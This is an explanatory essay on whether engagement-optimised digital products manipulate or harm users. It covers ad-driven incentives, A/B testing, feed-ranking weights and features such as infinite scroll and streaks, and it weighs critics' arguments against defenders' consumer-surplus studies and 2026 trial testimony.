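# Engagement-Optimised Design: Whether Products Built to Hold Attention Manipulate or Harm Their Users

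## How products are built to hold attention

Engagement-optimised design means choosing a digital product's content and features to increase engagement, which is measured through user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. Social media feeds, short-video apps, news sites and some chatbots all do this to a degree. Critics say that it manipulates and harms users. Defenders say that making a product people like is not harmful. A third view blames the measurements, because a company can tune its product to get more clicks whether or not users are later glad they clicked.

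In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission proposed a KIDS Act and a Digital Fairness Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) replied that the category is "made-up" and that no clinical evidence shows its features cause addiction. There is less disagreement about how the products work than about what to call them, and much of the information about how they work is public.

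### Why advertising rewards time

A service that charges its users nothing and sells advertising earns money each time it shows someone an ad. Its revenue is roughly

number of users × time per user × ads per minute × price per ad.

Advertisers' bids set the price of an ad, and people will sit through only so many ads per minute. That leaves the number of users and the time each spends as ways to raise ad revenue, and both depend on whether people come back and how long they stay.

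Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. It showed 14 per cent more ads than a year earlier and charged 12 per cent more for each, which together account for nearly all of the 27 per cent growth in its advertising revenue. Daily users grew by only 3 per cent, so the average user saw more ads, though not necessarily because they spent longer on the apps. PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* reports that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, credited engagement and new users but also "ad load optimizations", or changes in how many ads the company fits into a feed. Meta (2025) has also told investors that its recommendation systems led to 5 per cent more time on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and 10 per cent more on Threads, its text-based app.

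The time users spend on a product also earns the company money indirectly. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) describes a loop in which people who stay longer provide more data, which makes the service's recommendations more effective. The incentive to hold attention has a limit, because someone who closes an app feeling cheated may not open it again. How well that limit protects users depends on whether the company's testing detects their growing dissatisfaction in time.

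### How testing turns the incentive into design

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on users. A company shows version A of its product to one random group and version B to another, then compares the groups on a measure it cares about, such as how many people open the app on a given day. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The company keeps the version that does better on that measure and tests the next idea against it.

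Suppose a team tests three shades of red for the unread-message badge and finds that the brightest increases time in the app by half a per cent. The team can adopt it without knowing why it works. If the company accepts a hundred such changes and the gains compound, time in the app rises by about 65 per cent, even though no one proposed an increase that large. Selective breeding works in a similar way, since a farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk ends up with a different animal without knowing any genetics.

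It can also defeat people who are trying to do something else. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), drawing on internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained models to sort posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". Posts with wide reach were more likely to be bad, so Facebook built a model to demote bad posts. The first version worked, but the test showed that people opened the app less often, a measure the company watched closely. Facebook deployed a weaker version, although no one there had set out to promote posts that users thought bad for the world.

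Tests also miss some of a change's effects. Narayanan points out that a company can easily detect users who leave within days because a change annoyed them, but can hardly detect those who decide after six months that the app has done nothing for them, because few tests run that long and the product has changed many times in between. Tests can't detect effects on society at large, because these reach both groups in the experiment.

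Parts of the product are still deliberate. Narayanan distinguishes recommendation algorithms, which use very little psychological insight, from interfaces, where behavioural expertise is useful and platforms have hired hundreds of psychologists. He calls the industry's reliance on quick, automatic reactions "entirely intentional".

### How a ranking system orders a feed

The recommender system, the software that selects and orders items for each person, is the part of the product that changes most from user to user. Most large recommender systems follow the same four steps. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code and a description of its "For You" feed, so that feed is a convenient example.

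The system first gathers candidates. X takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and muted keywords. On a big platform, this step cuts the available material to perhaps a few hundred items, few enough for a slower and more accurate model to examine.

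For each candidate post, X's model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. It learns to do this from past engagement, and X reports that it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant. In Narayanan's summary, such models base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

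The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action).

X gives positive weights to actions such as likes and reposts, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The system then makes some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author, sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list.

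An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two posts are candidates for the feed of a user who cycles to work. One is a friend's careful guide to a quiet route across town, and the other is a stranger's claim that cyclists deserve whatever happens to them on the road. If asked the next day, the user would rate the guide eight out of ten and the stranger's post three.

| Action | Weight | Probability, route guide | Probability, insult |
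|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Report | −50 | 0 | 0.004 |
| **Score** | | **0.55** | **1.35** |

The insult ranks first, with more than twice the guide's score. The user is four times as likely to *like* the guide, but the insult's 8 per cent chance of drawing an angry reply adds 1.2 points at this weight, which outweighs everything else. The penalty for reports barely lowers the insult's score, because few people report a post that merely irritates them. It would have to be five times as large to close the gap. Cutting the weight on comments from 15 to below about 3.6 would reverse the order. The score does not include the user's own rating of the posts. The predictions may already be perfectly accurate, in which case a better model would not move the guide up.

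Real weights have been just as lopsided. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour friends and family over brands and media, and gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. By 2019 its staff had noticed that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects this only moved the advantage to posts that start arguments, but he acknowledges that the documents are not enough to confirm this. If the file quoted in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* is accurate, Twitter's 2023 weights made a reply worth 27 retweets or 54 likes.

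Other services predict different things. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time. It stopped ranking them by click rate in 2012, after that method filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, with a strong bonus for videos that people watch to the end.

These systems cannot reliably predict whether a user will engage with a particular post. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a given recommendation below 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The systems work better in aggregate, finding posts that many people will respond to and matching unusual posts to the few who care for them.

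### The features and the mechanisms claimed for them

Ranking determines what a user sees next, and other features affect whether the user stays or returns. The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms) sorts these features by function: infinite scroll and autoplay keep a session going, while push notifications start a new one.

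Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Both are said to work by removing stopping cues, the ends of pages and episodes at which people would otherwise decide whether to go on. *Beyond Transparency*, a commentary on the EU's case against TikTok, names the "deliberate absence of stopping cues" as a design feature in its own right. The European Commission went further in its preliminary finding in that case in February 2026, which IT-Online reported as saying that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content, which shifts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce self-control. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

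Much of the evidence people cite about attention-holding features is correlational. Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ADDICT*, report that infinite scroll, autoplay and urgent notifications are associated with compulsive and addiction-like patterns of use. The features may cause such use, or people prone to it may gravitate to the apps that have them. Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025), in *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, asked people in Germany how far they thought the features influenced them. Their answers are useful, but they are a poor guide to an effect that supposedly bypasses attention. A better method is to switch autoplay off for a random half of users. Any large platform can do that quickly, but platforms publish little: as of 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies by major platforms on the effects of their own algorithms. Even a clear result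 would not show why autoplay has an effect. If people watch less without it, they may have stopped to think, or they may only have found pressing a button a nuisance.

Notifications, such as a buzz or a badge, remind people of an app when they are doing something else. The claim is that after enough repetitions, the cue alone triggers a habit of checking. In an experiment, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Notifications do affect behaviour, but people seem to tire of them or turn against them. A company that ran only a short test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both its own interests and its users'.

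Unpredictable rewards are the best-known mechanism, but the case for their role relies on the most inference. In B. F. Skinner's laboratory, pigeons that received food after an unpredictable number of pecks pecked fast and steadily, and continued long after the food stopped. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. The argument is that feeds do too, because most posts are dull, an occasional one is delightful, and users can't tell which swipe will bring it. Popular accounts often also cite dopamine, a brain chemical whose release in monkeys tracks unexpected rewards. Arguing by analogy from these experiments is reasonable, but Skinner's pigeons were hungry and had little else to do. The unpredictability may also be unintended, since a recommender that usually picks posts the user finds dull will produce it anyway.

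Streaks count the consecutive days on which someone has used an app or exchanged messages with a friend, and reset to zero after a missed day. The mechanism claimed is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Psychologists established that tendency largely through choices over money and small goods, and its extension to a number on a screen is an inference, if a natural one. Streaks also show why it is hard to condemn a feature in the abstract. A person who wants to learn Spanish may be grateful for a counter that gets them to practise on a bad day. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, warn that careless regulation could lose such benefits for people who use the features responsibly. (TikTok and Snapchat were among the companies that supported the project, though they bear no responsibility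 for its contents.)

Like counts show approval publicly as a number. People who post are said to return to see whether their count has risen, and to compare themselves with others whose counts are higher. This claim relies on both unpredictable reward and social comparison, so the uncertainty about unpredictable reward applies here too. Unlike the other features, likes also provide data for the ranking system, which predicts future likes from users' past behaviour, including their previous likes.

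### What it would mean for a feature to count as a harm

Showing that a feature lengthens use does not show that it harms anyone, since a better novel also keeps people up at night. To harm someone, in the sense used here, is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way they have a moral claim against, whether or not it leaves them worse off. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an existing one harms the existing baker without wronging him. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary, and never acts on it or tells anyone, wrongs the friend but may do no harm.

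People arguing about engagement use "harm" to mean both ideas, and also a third. A streaming service, for example, might start the next episode after a five-second countdown.

A nurse lets autoplay run until two in the morning and is exhausted and low the next day. Without autoplay she would have gone to bed earlier, so the feature has lowered her well-being. The evidence for this kind of claim is a comparison of her mood, sleep or health with and without the feature.

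A student had decided to watch one episode and watched three. He enjoyed them, slept well enough and missed no deadline, but he acted against his reflective preference, which is what he wants on consideration, including which of his impulses he wants to act on. Whether he is worse off depends on what well-being is. He is worse off if it consists in getting what one wants on reflection, but not if it consists in feeling good. Researchers cannot tell from mood data whether people are acting against their reflective preferences. They need evidence of what people choose for themselves in advance, whether they take up tools that limit their use, and what they regret.

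Now suppose the company set the countdown to five seconds because it found that tired older viewers cannot find the cancel button in that time. A retired teacher watches another episode as a result. She loves it and had no other plans for the evening, so neither her mood nor her intentions have suffered. She could still object that the company got its extra hour by bypassing her judgement. If she is right, the company has wronged her by manipulating her, even if surveys show that its viewers are happy.

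Her complaint depends on what manipulation is. Persuasion is influence by reasons or honest appeals that a person can weigh and reject. Coercion works by force or threat, leaving no acceptable alternative. Manipulation, a third kind of influence, gets someone to act by misusing the way they make decisions, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a known weakness, though philosophers disagree about exactly what makes influence manipulative. An accurate notification that a friend has written is honest information. An employer who will sack anyone not on the company app is coercing them. An advertisement disguised as a notification of a friend's message is manipulation on almost any account.

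Infinite scroll is harder to classify. It may be manipulation, or it may be a convenience like an escalator. It isn't coercion, because nobody has to keep scrolling, or persuasion in the ordinary sense, because it offers no reasons. Spain's data protection and competition authorities, the AEPD and CNMC, lean towards calling it manipulation in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, where they write that many platforms hold attention by "exploiting well-known psychological vulnerabilities". But a feature can exploit a vulnerability that nobody meant to target. If a company tested forty versions of a countdown and kept the one that produced the most viewing, its staff may never have learned that this version worked by running out before tired people could react. The teacher's evening went the same way in either case, but whether she has the same complaint depends on whether manipulation requires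 intent.

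## The case that this design manipulates and harms users

Some of the best-known critics of engagement optimisation used to work in the industry. James Williams was a strategist at Google before he studied philosophy at Oxford, and Tristan Harris was a designer at Google before he became a campaigner. They argue that companies optimise their products for goals users do not share, and put so much effort into it that users' self-control is not enough to resist.

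### Goals that users do not share

Williams (2018), in *Stand Out of Our Light*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People have goals of their own, such as learning the piano or seeing more of their family, and they expect technology to help.
2. Companies judge their products by time on site, clicks and views. Nobody wakes up hoping to spend as much time as possible on social media.
3. Companies have far greater means of steering people towards those numbers than people have of resisting.
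4. The products therefore keep leading people away from what they meant to do. Williams calls such design adversarial and thinks nobody should have to put up with it.

He compares the products to a satnav that any sensible driver would return to the shop, because it takes them to the right address on the first trip, a few streets short of it on the second and miles away on the third.

Companies judge their products by such numbers, but a company can have different goals from its customers without working against them. A restaurant serves meals to make money, for example, and its diners usually still get the dinner they want. Williams's argument depends on cases where the goals conflict and the company pursues its own, as when Facebook chose to demote posts "bad for the world" less strongly so that people would keep opening the app. The satnav comparison rests on the assumption that such cases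 are the norm, but how common they are is an empirical question.

The claim about unequal means is easier to support. Williams says that advising people to use more willpower leaves each of them alone against thousands of psychologists, statisticians and designers whose job is to wear that willpower down. Knowing the tricks may not help much either. At Google, he pinned a list of cognitive biases beside his desk and found it made no difference. He also cites "ego depletion", the hypothesis that willpower runs down with use. Large replications have since found an effect close to zero, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because users can't match a company's ability to run a thousand experiments on how to keep them in an app at midnight.

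One of his own stories complicates the case. At school he loaded Tetris onto his graphing calculator, began opening it without deciding to, and failed a test for the first time in his life. Nobody had tuned the calculator to hold his attention. People can evidently lose self-control without such tuning, so the complaint against companies has to be about what the tuning adds.

Harris explains why well-meaning people build such products. He describes a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" in which an app that gives up an effective trick loses its users' time to a rival that kept it. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, by Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, similarly treats attention as a common good threatened by over-exploitation, and proposes a tax on capturing it. Fishing crews face the same problem, since a crew that holds back mostly leaves more fish for the others. Williams therefore declines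 to blame individual designers.

He thinks the damage occurs at three levels. People fail to do what they set out to do in the moment, they lose track of their longer-term aims, and eventually they become less able to work out what their aims should be. A common example of the first is picking up a phone to check the weather and putting it down twenty minutes later. The third would be by far the most serious, but it is also the hardest to test.

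Williams writes that demanding randomised trials before acting is like demanding proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. He also refuses to weigh the products' benefits against their harms, because that would concede that it is acceptable for technology to work against its users as long as they get something in return. Both positions make sense if the complaint is that companies wrong their users. But the army comparison assumes the hostility that the argument was supposed to establish, and it gives no reason to believe that users are worse off.

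### Whether the argument also counts against novels

In American Compass' *attention economy author discussion*, a writer points out that authors also try to keep people reading. Television dramatists end episodes on cliffhangers, and good cooks use butter to make a sauce more appealing. If trying to hold people were enough to make a product adversarial, books, television dramas and good cooking would be adversarial too.

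Williams accepts that the motive is old but replies that today's persuasion is more powerful, more widespread and faster to change, and that fewer people control it. Harris makes the last point in a remark quoted in Bhargava and Velasquez's *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, saying that a handful of designers at a few Californian companies now influence the thoughts and choices of two billion people. Influence on that scale is a good reason to watch those companies closely, and it means that even a small harm per person would add up to a large one, but it doesn't show that there is any harm.

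A better reply is that a feed keeps adapting to each person as they use it. Television companies have long used audience ratings to decide what to make, but every viewer of a channel saw the same programme. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, list personalisation and opacity among the "aggravating factors" of manipulation online. The phrase is well chosen, because an aggravating factor makes an existing offence worse, and adapting to one person is not an offence in itself. A good tutor does it too, and the pupil benefits. Adaptation gives a company more power over a user, and whether that is bad depends on how the company uses it.

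The most useful reply draws on Bhargava and Velasquez's argument that social media could provide nearly all of its benefits, such as finding old friends, sharing knowledge and organising, without the features that hold people longest. This suggests testing a feature by removing it and seeing what the user loses. A thriller is worse without suspense, as is a sauce without its butter, but a feed without infinite scroll still contains every post, and the reader only has to tap occasionally to see more.

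Under this test, critics can object to autoplay without objecting to cliffhangers. They can also object to streaks and nagging notifications, at least where users would not miss them if they were removed. Ranking is much harder to object to, because the predictions used to keep someone scrolling are also used to find posts she would have been sorry to miss. Critics who accept this test don't have to object to novels, but they can no longer treat everything that holds attention as suspect.

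### Why addicting users might be worse than selling cigarettes

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that social media companies addict some of their users, and that this is a distinctive kind of wrong. Their charge is narrower than that of Williams, who says his case does not depend on addiction. They use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's definition, under which an addictive activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood, must be done more and more to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, creates conflict and draws the person back after attempts to quit. Whether much heavy use fits that definition is disputed, and the studies they cite put the share of addicted users between 9 per cent of young Peruvians and 37 per cent of a sample of Indian students. Bhargava and Velasquez take no position on whether companies intend to addict users.

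The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that addiction to these products damages seven of them, including health, clear thought, play and the ability to direct one's own life. Much of the damage occurs because using the app takes time from sleep, study and friendship, and constant checking interrupts the hours that remain. They argue that the products' benefits do not excuse this harm, because the products could provide the same benefits without the addictive features.

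Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that companies demean users by using their own behaviour to deepen their addiction. Cigarettes stay the same as a smoker develops tolerance, but a feed changes in response to data the user supplies. Bhargava and Velasquez compare this to a café that secretly makes a customer's coffee more addictive with every cup. They consider it more demeaning than paternalism, because a paternalist thinks you don't know what is good for you but at least cares about it, while these companies treat your good as irrelevant.

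This argument has a gap, because a ranking system learns what a person will watch for longer, which is not necessarily what will addict them. Bhargava and Velasquez themselves say that long use is only fallible evidence of addiction. If a woman loves lute music and her feed shows her more of it as a result, she has no obvious grounds for feeling insulted. The argument is much stronger for someone who scrolls until three every morning and hates it. Unless the company has designed the system to treat these two cases differently, it learns from both in the same way.

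Bhargava and Velasquez's last argument is that social media companies exploit their users. Following the philosopher Allen Wood, they define exploitation as taking advantage of someone's weakness for one's own ends. This is not always wrong, since a basketball player may exploit a defender's lapse of attention, but it becomes wrong when it also shows disrespect. They say that social media companies exploit a craving, as drug dealers do, and that social media users cannot get away from the reminders. A recovering gambler can avoid casinos, but someone who has given up Instagram still needs a phone or computer for work, university or medical results, and each use may revive the craving.

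Bhargava and Velasquez add that the business model makes things worse, because a feed that sells advertising depends for its income on the hours of use that do the damage. A cigarette company, by contrast, would earn just as much if its customers built model bridges out of the cigarettes they bought, and a streaming service collects the same subscription from someone who hardly watches. This contrast is slightly overstated, since people who don't smoke their cigarettes rarely keep buying them, and subscribers who stop watching tend to cancel. "Worse than cigarettes" refers to how badly the company treats the user, which could be true even if the user suffers far less than a smoker. Smoking kills up to half of those who never quit, and Bhargava and Velasquez do not suggest that social media does anything comparable.

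### Whether the market in attention is noxious

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) consider whether the market for attention is itself at fault, rather than particular companies. They examine two linked trades: users give their attention in return for a service, and the company auctions that attention to advertisers. They judge these trades by a standard from the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market noxious when it is toxic to important human values. A market can fail this standard in four ways, and a bad enough failure in any one of them makes it noxious.

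| Way of failing | Example from another market | What Castro and Pham cite |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to individuals | A trade that leaves people destitute | Depression, loneliness and self-harm among heavy users |
| Harm to society | A market in votes | Polarisation and extremism |
| Weakened agency | Treating young children or addicts as fully responsible buyers | Design methods that build habits |
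| Vulnerability | Sweatshop labour | People who cannot afford to stay off the platforms |

The evidence on individual harm is the most dated. It comes largely from surveys and small trials published between 2013 and 2017, and researchers have done much more work since. Even at the time, Castro and Pham acknowledged that older adults might benefit from social media. Satz's standard of extreme harm is also demanding. A slight fall in average mood would not meet it, though serious harm to a minority might.

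Critics rely on statements from people in the industry to argue that these designs weaken users' agency. Nir Eyal's design manual *Hooked* (2014) teaches a four-step cycle: prompt the user, get them to act, reward them unpredictably, and have them put something of their own into the product. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its creators had consciously exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". These statements are good evidence of what some designers were trying to do, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. The author of a manual has an incentive to say that his method works, and Parker had stepped down as president before Facebook had a news feed or a like button.

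Castro and Pham propose warnings modelled on the cigarette labels that the United States introduced in the 1960s, along with limits on children's access. They do not want to ban the market, because they want a remedy that treats users as agents. This principle is attractive but hard to reconcile with their diagnosis. If the products work by getting around people's judgement, warnings that appeal to that judgement may do little good.

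Browne and Watzl (2025) argue in *The attention market* that attention markets sell the power to influence what people attend to, which in turn shapes what people experience, believe and do. They conclude that the classical liberal defence of free markets does not cover this trade. That defence depends partly on markets letting people act on their own choices, so it is less convincing when what they sell is influence over those choices. But their objection also applies to billboards, so those who accept it still have to say how much influence is too much.

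### Whether users can leave

Critics have several answers to the point that people can delete an app they think is bad for them. These answers apply to different people and products.

One argument is that people who leave a platform lose touch with those who stay. Castro and Pham report that 97 per cent of American pupils in their final year of school used social media in 2015, and that weddings and business deals increasingly depended on platforms such as Facebook and WhatsApp. In a University of Oslo press release, Watzl says that people who contact a friend online have to use a "street" that a private company owns.

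This explains why people keep their accounts better than it explains how long they spend on them. A bridesmaid may need the group chat but not the two hours of videos she watches afterwards. The chat can lead to the videos when a company puts both in one app, because anyone who opens it for the chat has to scroll past the videos. The answer barely applies to a news site or a video app full of strangers, since most people could stop using either without losing a friend.

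Some companies have also made leaving a nuisance. Bhargava and Velasquez describe the steps needed to deactivate a Facebook account when they wrote. The user had to find the right entry in a menu of thirteen, then choose from another menu of five. Facebook then showed photographs of five friends, said that each would miss the user, and asked for one of ten reasons for leaving, each of which opened a pop-up window. Someone who chose permanent deletion had to stay away for thirty days, and a single login during that time, even an accidental one, cancelled the deletion. Critics can object to this without relying on a theory of addiction. It is also one of the easiest problems to fix, and fixing it would not change the feed.

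Children are the clearest exception to the idea that users can look after themselves. A ten-year-old cannot legally buy cigarettes or enter a casino, but can open an account by typing in a false date of birth. Many people who would let adults make their own mistakes would still intervene to protect children. In *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, a paper for the digital-rights network EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) warn that focusing on minors alone encourages intrusive age checks that shut young people out and leave the products as harmful as before. They may be right about the policy, but the case for protecting adults needs other support, because it cannot rest on immaturity.

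Williams objects to telling people to unplug, because it treats it as acceptable for a product to work against the people who keep using it. He has a point, since a restaurant that pads its bills wrongs its customers even if there is another restaurant next door. But the ease of leaving still matters to whether people are harmed. If they could easily leave and choose to stay, critics have to explain why staying makes them worse off. Habit and poor self-control might explain it, but critics need evidence that they do.

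Aylsworth and Castro (2022), in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, give a Kantian argument that people owe it to themselves to be "digital minimalists", whose use of technology is intentional and does not conflict with their ends. They argue that mobile devices threaten autonomy, which they take to involve at least the ability to set and pursue ends for oneself. They also argue that people have a matching duty to others, to be "attention ecologists". It would be odd if ordinary users had such duties and the companies that design the products had none.

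An argument from autonomy can explain what is wrong even when the user enjoys the product. A student who planned to watch one episode and enjoyed three has still failed to pursue a goal he set himself. The stronger claim that he has lost some of his *ability* to pursue his goals needs more evidence than one long evening, though a year of such evenings might be enough.

### Whether the imbalance itself is the unfairness

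A company can run experiments on millions of people, record where each of them pauses and change the product overnight. A user sees only one version and cannot know what the others looked like or why the company chose this one. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat conclude that neither consent forms nor personal vigilance can protect people, because they cannot detect or resist what is influencing them. Albert, Sax and Helberger, in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief from May 2026, likewise trace manipulative and addictive design to the incentives of the business model and to imbalances of power and information. They want the law to address that root cause "rather than isolated symptoms".

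Suppose a law bans infinite scroll, so a company puts the ends back on its pages and tests different kinds of ending. One version leaves the top of a photograph showing at the bottom of the screen, and people tap to see the rest. (Bhargava and Velasquez cite a description of Pinterest using cut-off images this way.) The company has obeyed the law, but its users stay almost as long as before. Regulators can ban cut-off photographs too, but they need years to ban another feature, and the company needs perhaps two weeks to find a substitute.

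Supporters of this view therefore want to regulate the process that produces the features. Both papers would reverse the burden of proof, so that companies have to show their designs are fair. EDRi's paper would also require companies to keep records of their designs and experiments, and let regulators see what their A/B tests were meant to achieve. Both papers call for an expanded blacklist of prohibited practices, but argue against relying on lists alone.

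The structural argument is strongest when it combines three facts. A company that sells advertising knows far more than its users, earns more when they stay longer, and has no general duty to act in their interests. The imbalance of knowledge is not unfair in itself. A surgeon knows far more than a patient, who benefits from that knowledge, but the surgeon has a duty to act in the patient's interests and can lose the right to practise for neglecting it. Together, the three facts support an objection without proof that anyone has suffered, just as a tenant can object to a landlord keeping a spare key before anything has gone missing.

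Specifying what a company would have to prove is difficult because a large platform makes thousands of small changes, and almost any of them might exploit somebody. If the standard is vague, a cautious company may run fewer tests, even of the kind that help users, such as Facebook's year-long test of notifications. A workable duty therefore has to distinguish between tests by what the company measures and how it uses the results.

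## The case that attractive products are not harmful in themselves

Defenders of these products point out that billions of people choose to use them and would be annoyed to lose them. They argue that critics notice a product is popular and then look for a trick to explain it. Some defenders have money at stake, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to ignore them.

### Use as a sign of value

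In early 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Los Angeles jury of his "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them. He was testifying in the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to be heard by a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and worsened her depression. When her lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also use something more if it is addictive, Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

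His assumption is a version of revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. It is a sensible starting point. If a man has played five-a-side football every Tuesday for ten years, he probably likes it, and anyone who claims otherwise needs a good reason.

Time spent is a crude measure of value, though, because people often spend longer on chores such as washing up than on things they value more, such as phoning their mothers. Economists instead ask how much money someone would want in exchange for giving a product up for a while. The answer measures consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that people who give up a product also stop paying for it, so they subtract that saving from the amount they ask for.

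The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers put such questions to about 80,000 people online. The table gives the median price named by American users, meaning that half wanted more and half wanted less. Most figures come from MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information Age* (2019). The figure for video comes from *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

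| Service | Median price of going without |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 a year |
| Email | $8,414 a year |
| Digital maps | $3,648 a year |
| Video streaming | about $1,100 a year |
| Facebook | $40–50 a month |

The answers about search, email, maps and video were hypothetical, so nobody had to give up search engines for a year in return for $17,530, a figure Marginal Revolution found hard to believe. The Facebook figure is more trustworthy because the researchers made some people leave the site to collect their money. *How much is social media worth?* describes real auctions, run by two other teams, in which Facebook users bid for payment to leave, under rules that made it best to bid their true price.

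In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) used real offers on a much larger scale. They offered 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to stop using the site for a month, and warned them that they might have to go through with it. About 81 per cent of those offered $5 refused, as did 24 per cent of those offered $100. The median price for giving up Facebook for the month was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. To value nine other services, they asked people to pick the most and least valuable items from short lists, then used the Facebook offers to convert the rankings into money. The ten services together were valued at $2.52 trillion a year, about 6 per cent of the countries' combined GDP, and poorer people gained relatively more.

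Five of the eight people who wrote that study worked for Meta during the research, and Brynjolfsson and Collis had previously accepted unrestricted gifts from the company. Savchuk (2024) reports in *How Much Is Your Favorite Free App Worth to You?* that Meta had no veto over the published results. ITIF (2023) publicised the results as evidence of how digital goods benefit consumers.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2026) applies the same method to chatbots. It estimates that Americans were gaining $172 billion a year from them in March 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025 and far more than the companies earned. Users wanted a mean of $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month but a median of only $11.40, so a minority who named very high prices account for most of the gain. Using the median for all 115 million users would give about $16 billion a year. The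 mean is the right average for calculating a total, but the total then depends heavily on how seriously that minority took the question.

### What the prices can't settle

A heavy smoker would want more money for a month without cigarettes than an occasional smoker would. Part of that price reflects the pleasure of smoking and part reflects the misery of stopping, but an economist sees only the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much money people would want for giving up chatbots was how often they used them. This could be because people use more of what they value, but also because frequent use makes a product harder to give up. Economists who paid people to stay off Facebook found that those people valued it somewhat less afterwards, which suggests that habit raises the price a little.

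A bigger problem is that these studies measure the value of the whole service, while critics mostly object to parts of it. A grandmother might want $200 to give up Facebook for a month, because her family's photographs are there, and also be willing to pay $5 to get rid of autoplaying videos. To find out what infinite scroll is worth to users, researchers would have to offer them the same feed with and without it.

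The rankings also suggest that much of the value lies outside the feeds that critics worry about most. Google Search came first, ahead of meeting friends in person, while TikTok, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat came last. Facebook accounted for just under a tenth of the total, $246 billion of $2.52 trillion. The participants were all Facebook users, and Snapchat has few users in some of the countries, so people who use TikTok or Snapchat might rank those services much higher. YouTube, which has both autoplay and a powerful recommender system, also ranked near the top. Even so, while the figures are a good argument against abolishing these services, few critics propose that, and the figures only weakly support leaving the design unchanged.

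### What the executives said they were aiming for

Zuckerberg also testified that Meta no longer sets goals for time spent on its apps. He said he had decided to focus on "utility and value instead", the Daily Journal reports. Lanier produced a 2016 email in which Zuckerberg described aiming to raise time on the apps by 12 per cent over three years. According to Good Morning America (2026), Zuckerberg answered that "we changed that".

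Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, faced similar questions about an old company goal of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. He replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time", according to Dawn's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. He also told jurors that YouTube's recommendation engine was designed to limit endless scrolling, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial*.

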